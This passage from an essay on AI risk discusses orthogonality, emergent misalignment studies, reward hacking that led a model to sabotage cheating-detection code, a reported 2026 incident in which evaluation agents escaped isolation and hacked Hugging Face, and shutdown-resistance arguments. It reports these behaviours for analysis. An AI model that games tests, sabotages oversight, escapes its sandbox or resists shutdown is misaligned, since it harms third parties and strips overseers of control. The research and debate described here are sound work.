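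Häggström's reply works for a system that has a single clear goal and consults it before every decision. The evidence suggests that language models have messier tendencies, which reflection might well change. So Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger for the systems companies are building than for the paperclip maximiser. But reflection could make a muddled system worse as well as better, and Müller and Cannon don't show that it leads to ethics. They also concede that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

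Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate intelligence from goals. She sees human intelligence as a tightly integrated whole that includes emotions, desires and social judgement. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other qualities, by being embedded in human culture, and that common sense would temper how it pursued them. She admits that she can't prove this. She still held this view in 2024, when, according to Swoboda and colleagues, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values.

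Mitchell was perceptive about how machines would learn, since language models did get their common sense from an immense amount of human writing. But this is less reassuring than she suggests, because human culture does not teach only kindness. Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners, grew up in human society and had all the common sense that Mitchell asks for, yet Armstrong lists him among intelligent people with terrible ethics.

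### The drive to dominate

Pinker and LeCun doubt that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that humans combine intelligence with a drive to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, and that engineers who build an intelligent system have no reason to add the drive. LeCun makes the same point in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, saying that evolution gave us the desire to control resources and influence others because it helped us survive.

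Bostrom, who is on the other side of the larger debate, agrees with much of this. He repeats Yudkowsky's observation about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed monsters from space carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists gave the monsters human desires without asking how a creature with a different evolutionary history would have acquired them. Hatred and the desire for revenge also have an evolutionary history, so it would be the same mistake to expect them in every intelligent machine.

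Yampolskiy replies briefly that research shows such drives appearing for economic and game-theoretic reasons. He means instrumental convergence, which could lead a system to seek control over resources even if it doesn't value control for its own sake. LeCun knows this argument and answers that engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to build a robot that would do anything to fetch coffee and leave out obvious safeguards.

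A different reply to the argument from evolution is that natural selection shaped the people who wrote the text from which language models learn, even though it never acted on the models themselves. Those people expressed their drives in their writing, so a model that predicts human writing has to predict boasts, threats and plans for revenge. Whether this gives a trained model anything like a drive is an empirical question, and some experiments since 2025 provide relevant evidence.

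### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that at first looks like malice arising without a cause. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example paired a request for Python coding help with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples had anything to do with violence or power.

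The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave almost none.

The controls are the most informative part. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security. The answers in the second control contained the same sort of code as those in the original experiment, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. The answers differed in the kind of character they suggested, which was someone who sabotages a trusting user in the original experiment and someone who helps a teacher in the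 control.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance. Training on bad advice in any of these fields produced broad misalignment, but training on the corresponding good advice did not. In an example from OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

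The OpenAI team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning. They gave it higher scores for wrong answers instead of written examples to imitate, and it too became misaligned well beyond the subject of its training. Because a score contains far less information than thousands of sample answers, Wang and colleagues suspect that the training strengthened something the model already contained.

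The researchers compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. They narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000 that had become more active, then to the ten of those that affected misalignment most. One of the ten, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a villain in a story or a Nazi war criminal. Artificially increasing this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer.

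In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Increasing a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 62%. They then searched a million web documents of the kind developers use for training to find those connected with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

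A villainous persona explains only part of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad examples also weakens some features, and that reactivating certain of these makes a misaligned model behave well again. Turning down many of the same features in a good model did little to make it misaligned. Fine-tuning therefore seems to move the model away from a helpful role as well as towards a villainous one. The forum post *Persona corruption and role miscasting in emergent misalignment* distinguishes two ways this could happen. Fine-tuning might make every role the model plays a little worse, or it might cause the model to play a bad person in more situations.

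### Learning to cheat

Companies don't normally train their models on sabotaged code, but they sometimes accidentally reward models for cheating when an evaluator has a flaw. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew allowed this.

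The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to do things that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

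One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Much the same happened in Betley's controls, where permission changed what the act implied about whoever performed it.

Wang and colleagues had found a narrower effect when they rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, but not broadly misaligned by their definition, which requires malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. When they fine-tuned models on human-written text instead of artificial examples, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. So ordinary training can produce these effects, but does not always do so.

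### Malice, a role, or neither

One test of malice is whether a model would sacrifice something to hurt people. Hostile answers to questions can't show this, because a model gives up nothing by writing them. Several of these answers don't even suggest malice. The user who was advised to rob a bank had asked for money, and robbery is a way to get it. The remark about enslaving humans comes closer to suggesting malice, but a novelist can write the same line for a character without meaning it.

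The hostility was also easy to remove. OpenAI reports that training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to zero on OpenAI's tests. That is 2% of the number of examples that caused the problem, and we would expect a deep-seated desire to be harder to remove. The Anthropic result is a reason for caution, though, because that model passed conversational tests but still misbehaved elsewhere.

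Imitation of a character explains most of the evidence better, including the controls, the features that respond to villains, and the reasoning models that sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy persona" before they answered. It also explains the breadth of the effect, because a character who sabotages a customer's code is likely to be unpleasant in other ways. The weakening of the assistant features is a partial loss of restraint, which is distinct from both malice and imitation.

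A model that is only playing a villain can still do damage. If it has access to a bank's computers, it can do what the villain would do, and the bank will lose the same money whether or not there is any hatred behind it. Explaining the behaviour as role-play matters mostly for prevention, because it directs attention to the training data and to what the rewarded behaviour implies. It also suggests that the trouble comes from these rather than from gradient descent itself. The same algorithm can train a network just as well on weather records, which contain no villains to imitate.

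### The attack on Hugging Face

The hardest case for the claim was a real attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. It recognised them as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

An independent investigation that METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR said that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

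The attack required great hacking skill and a surprising amount of coordination, but it doesn't show superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Hacking is a single field, and a computer can often check whether an attempt has worked. Skilled human teams have also broken into companies.

The agents were clearly autonomous, because they chose and carried out a long series of actions that no person had approved. It is harder to say whether they had aims of their own. Nobody assigned them the attack, but if METR is right, it grew out of the test that OpenAI had assigned, much as a student might break into the school office to find out how the teacher marks the exam.

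METR's finding suggests that the agents harmed Hugging Face as a means to an end and were indifferent to the company. They apparently wanted information and didn't care enough about its security to refrain from the attack. METR is rightly cautious in its wording, because the reasons an agent writes down may not match what caused its behaviour. Still, nothing in the finding suggests that the agents would have given up anything to hurt the company.

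Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in. LeCun thought only extremely careless engineers would leave out the obvious safeguards. But OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and believed it had succeeded, so ordinary mistakes by talented engineers seem to be enough to cause a break-in.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Calling the evaluations misconfigured puts part of the blame on the people who set them up. These incidents are therefore closer to accidents than to rebellion, although the models themselves carried out the breaches.

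The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested for similar behaviour in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to a September report in The Next Web, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If becoming more capable made models more considerate of others, we would expect the newer model to do this less often. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in training as well as ability. But the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect this result, since a more capable model can carry out more attacks and need not be any more reluctant to start them.

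## From goals to catastrophe, premise by premise

If METR is right about the attack on Hugging Face, the agents broke in because doing so would help them achieve another goal. Some means are useful for so many different goals that several writers have tried to predict what advanced AI systems will do without knowing their goals. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about a stranger's ambitions can still guess that she would rather keep her savings than lose them.

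### Means that suit most ends

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, clarify its goals, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He wanted to show that a system with a harmless goal may still do harm.

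Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of most other things they want, and nobody has a drive to do it. He lists five goals of this kind:

- Staying in operation, because a system that is still running can keep working on its goal.
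- Keeping the same final goal, because a system whose goal changes will stop working on the present one.
- Becoming more intelligent, because better decisions make success more likely.
- Improving technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of what the system values.
- Acquiring resources, because matter and energy are useful for nearly any project.

Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. With more computers, it could calculate more digits. People might interfere, and they are made of matter the system could use. If it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it would stop cooperating.

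He allows for exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for more intelligence of its own. An agent that faces equally powerful rivals, or lacks efficient ways to turn raw materials into something useful, may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources.

### One way to stop and three ways to go on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. A simple example in the same style shows how it works. Suppose a robot can either let its owner switch it off, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose among outcomes A, B and C. Give each outcome a value drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so a robot that always chooses the best outcome will stay on three times in four.

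This robot usually stays on, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because three of the four outcomes its goal might favor require it to stay on. If staying on led to a million outcomes instead of three, shutdown would be best for only about one in a million randomly drawn goals.

The result does not depend on independent draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these give the highest value to A, B or C. Turner and colleagues' theorems have this form. Under certain conditions, if one set of options contains a copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its values favour the larger set as the smaller one.

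They define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount on later rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The subtraction removes a reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. After shutdown, the robot has only one outcome left, worth 1/2 on average. While it is on, it can take the best of three, worth 3/4 on average, so it has more power.

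Their example from the video game Pac-Man works the same way. If the player turns left, a ghost kills it and the game ends in a single final state, whereas turning right keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour turning right, including most of those unrelated to the game's score.

But gaining power is not always the best move. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn rewards, because it is a detour. A traveller faces a similar choice if she can change trains at a large station that serves three towns or a small one that serves two of them sooner. If she is equally likely to be going to any of the three, the small station is better two times in three.

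Turner and colleagues also state limits on their results. The theorems assume an agent that makes perfect decisions in a finite environment it can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely perfect. The theorems count reward functions, but designers try to pick good ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

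### Having power and going after it

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would be useful to it. The philosopher Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail.

The robot shows how much this matters. Suppose that resisting shutdown costs it c, on the same scale from 0 to 1. It will then resist only if the best of A, B and C beats S by more than c, which happens with probability

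3/4 − c + c⁴/4

The probability falls from 75% to 65% if the cost c is 0.1, to about 50% if it is 0.25, and to about 27% if it is 0.5. We can't learn how large c is by counting outcomes, and it could be very large for an attempt to overpower humanity.

Some people reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about what the agent wants, which the argument was supposed to avoid. He is right about drawbacks that depend on the agent's tastes. But the chance of failure is also a drawback, and greater ability would normally reduce it.

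Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Even then, he finds that it would be biased only towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. In the robot's case, surviving and keeping choices open are the same thing, but a robot that could survive only by locking itself in an empty cell would have no choices left if it did.

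Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The argument needs this premise because an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry, for example, has no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin considers two existing accounts of what "promotes" means, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the premise.

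The choice of account can change the answer. Buying a dairy farm makes someone more likely to have milk for breakfast than sitting still does, but not more likely than walking to the shop does. Still, a defender of instrumental convergence can avoid much of this dispute by asking which available action has the best expected result, since this requires comparing all the alternatives.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a catastrophe would take more than the pursuit of power. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. They hold back partly because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower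 humanity.

The theorem about shutdown does not establish that a catastrophe would follow, because a robot that refuses to be switched off could be doing something harmless, such as making tea. Its refusal would contribute to a catastrophe if it was already doing something catastrophic, or if it could stay on only by taking control away from people.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

The three-in-four figure assumes that every assignment of values is equally likely. Thorstad shows how odd this assumption can be with an example about himself. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. By the robot's arithmetic, three-quarters of the rearrangements of these values would have him commit a crime. Still, he doesn't help her by luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training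 doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either, and this is also the main weakness of the counting argument for scheming.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the robot's shutdown state became ten such states, staying on would be best in only 3 draws out of 13. Nobody would rely on this as a safety measure, because a sensible agent would presumably see the ten states as much the same. But if agents can value similar states alike, we can infer little about what they will do from the number of states.

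This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting, but it does not address other reasons to expect power-seeking. If developers reward a system for results on long projects, and access to money or computers improves those results, training may teach it to seek that access. The behaviour would then come from the rewards and the environment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) therefore treats the thesis as conditional, and says that the critics change what researchers have to show but do not remove the safety concern.

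Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals bad enough for a catastrophe. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, which refused and gave moral reasons. He argues that a system with this much moral understanding is unlikely to take such an instruction literally, and that every known case of a system learning the wrong goal is far milder than Russell's example.

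But as with Loosemore's argument, a model can know what people would object to without acting on it. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversations but not as an agent. The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after Thorstad's paper, was more serious than his examples from simple games, though still very far from disempowering humanity.

### Small jobs

In his 2019 report, Drexler used the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. According to that thesis, a superintelligent system can have a goal limited in time and scope, and power is of little use for many such goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and would delay the delivery if it stopped to improve its own mind or hoard resources.

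How much an agent can gain from power depends on how long its goal lasts. Suppose an agent has a one-hour task and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being switched off before it finishes. Making itself impossible to switch off could raise its chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. An agent with a ten-year goal and a 10% chance of shutdown each year has only a 35% chance of still being on at the end, so the same step could raise its chance of success by up to 65 percentage points.

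Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. An agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and keep gathering resources to recheck the count, since each check makes it slightly more certain of success. He adds the condition that acquiring the resources has no downside that matters to the agent. Real checks take time and electricity. If the agent is already 99.9% sure, all future checks together can add only 0.1 percentage points, so even a small penalty for using resources would make it stop, provided developers remember to include that penalty in the objective.

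Drexler's argument shows that great intelligence does not require a dangerous goal. It is less reassuring about current practice, because companies increasingly train agents on long projects, and even a system trained on many short jobs could learn a wider goal that helped with all of them.

### What Tarsney rescues

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees with the critics that nobody had properly proved the general claim, and tries to find out how much of it is true.

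He says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some small risk for it. Survival fits this pattern. With a little idealisation, surviving takes no options away, because an agent that survives can get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

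Real choices are rarely so tidy, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- In the veto position, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
- In the boost position, the agent picks one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the others have 1/6 each.

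An agent that is happy with three outcomes and hates the fourth gets a value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Neither position is more powerful for agents in general, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals.

The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would want that power, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world with many powerful agents, where even the strongest has little chance of such control, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little. The danger therefore depends partly on how far one system gets ahead of everyone else. Drexler makes this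 distinction when he separates an enormous ability from a dominant one.

Power, as Tarsney defines it, doesn't always come at other people's expense. He describes friends sharing a pizza who are so deferential that each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power tends to limit another's. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. If training reliably produced that aversion, it would matter more than any of the theorems.

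His result supports one premise of a longer argument. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

### The whole argument

The complete argument from general-purpose learning to catastrophe needs at least seven premises. The label after each one shows what it mainly concerns.

1. Developers will use general-purpose learning methods to build systems that outperform people at skills that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion and strategy. (Capability)
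2. Some of these systems will plan and act over long periods without a person approving each step. (Autonomy)
3. Training will leave some of them with lasting goals that nobody intended. (Goals)
4. Taking power from people would help them achieve those goals, and nothing else they value would outweigh the gain. (Goals)
5. Developers will fail to detect or correct these goals before the systems can act on them. (Goals, and the people who check them)
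6. The systems, alone or together, will overcome human resistance and gain lasting control. (Capability and autonomy)
7. This loss of control will be a catastrophe for humanity. (Consequences)

Each premise could be split further. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that some systems must know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system without this knowledge could not easily hide its goals from its developers.

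None of the premises requires malevolence. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates pi could satisfy all of them with no goal of causing or preventing human suffering. It would need great skill, permission or opportunity to act, and a goal that people obstructed. A malevolent system could satisfy the premises too, but adding malevolence as a premise would make the conclusion less likely, because one more thing would have to be true.

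The flexibility of a design algorithm directly supports only the capability premise, and is not enough to establish it. If varied training favours internal search, as Hubinger and colleagues argued, flexibility also gives some indirect support to the premise about unintended goals. The remaining premises depend on what people reward, what they allow, how well they check, and how the world would respond.

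### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, revised 2022). He avoided relying on very rapid self-improvement, a single system that dominates the world, or the assumption that AI systems maximise a utility function. Objections to those ideas therefore weaken his argument much less than they weaken the older versions.

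Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
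| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the misaligned ones seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

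His result was about 5%. Because it is the product of the premises' probabilities, changing one of them changes the result by the same proportion. Raising the probability that misaligned systems are easier to build than aligned ones from 40% to 80% doubles the result to about 10%, and lowering it to 10% reduces the result to 1.3%. Treating it as certain that such systems will be possible raises the result to 7.9%, but treating the last premise as certain raises it only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

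In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes in the individual probabilities are enough to produce a similar rise. Raising the first five by no more than 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, brings the product to about 10%.

### Too many premises

One objection is that multiplying a long list of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to say 98% about anything in the future, so they say 80%. Six premises at 80% multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%. An author could therefore make a catastrophe seem less likely just by describing it in more detail.

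People also find it hard to take the earlier premises fully into account. Someone estimating whether power-seeking would grow into complete disempowerment has to assume that highly capable misaligned systems are already in use and have done enormous damage. If they picture today's world instead, their estimate will probably be too low. A chain of premises also leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome. For example, misaligned systems might come into wide use because some developers are careless, even if aligned ones were no harder to build.

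These points are reasons to check the estimate, but they don't show how far off it is or even that it is too low. It can also be too high, because a detailed story in which every step sounds plausible may seem more likely than it is. One good check is to reverse the argument and list what must go right to avoid catastrophe. If four things must go right, each with a probability of 80%, the chance that all of them do is only 41%. Someone who finds both this argument and the original convincing doesn't yet have a stable opinion.

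### Numbers without a record

A more basic complaint is that the probabilities aren't based on data. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves. Carlsmith's numbers are his own degrees of confidence. Gallow writes of the whole debate that people can't easily identify the dangers of AI from an armchair and need more careful empirical work.

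If we keep Carlsmith's figures for whether the systems are possible, whether there are incentives to build them and whether disempowerment would be bad, but suppose that each of the other three could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the combined probability ranges from 0.05% to 36%. Almost any policy could look sensible somewhere in that range.

Even so, policy decisions depend on some estimate of the probability, even an unstated one. A government that spends nothing on the risk is acting as if the probability were very low, and it has no better forecasting record to support that view. The individual premises are also easier to study than the total. Researchers can test whether models learn unintended goals, whether developers detect them, and whether systems resist correction, and the answers should change the probabilities in particular rows of the table. The overall estimate is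 hardly better than a guess as a measurement, and is most useful for showing which disagreements matter.

### Catastrophe without an autonomous system

Carlsmith notes that there are many other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophes, and several of them require no autonomous system. The drug-design program that proposed chemical weapons only printed a list of molecules, and a similar tool for viruses could give a small group the means to start a pandemic. A government could use AI to design weapons or run mass surveillance and make its own rule almost impossible to overturn. Engineers could copy a design with a hidden flaw into many power grids or medical devices, which could then all fail at once. In each of these cases people supply the goals and carry out the actions, so safeguards against power-seeking AI would not stop them. It would be more useful to screen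 orders for dangerous DNA, limit who can use the most hazardous tools, and test designs independently before many people depend on them.
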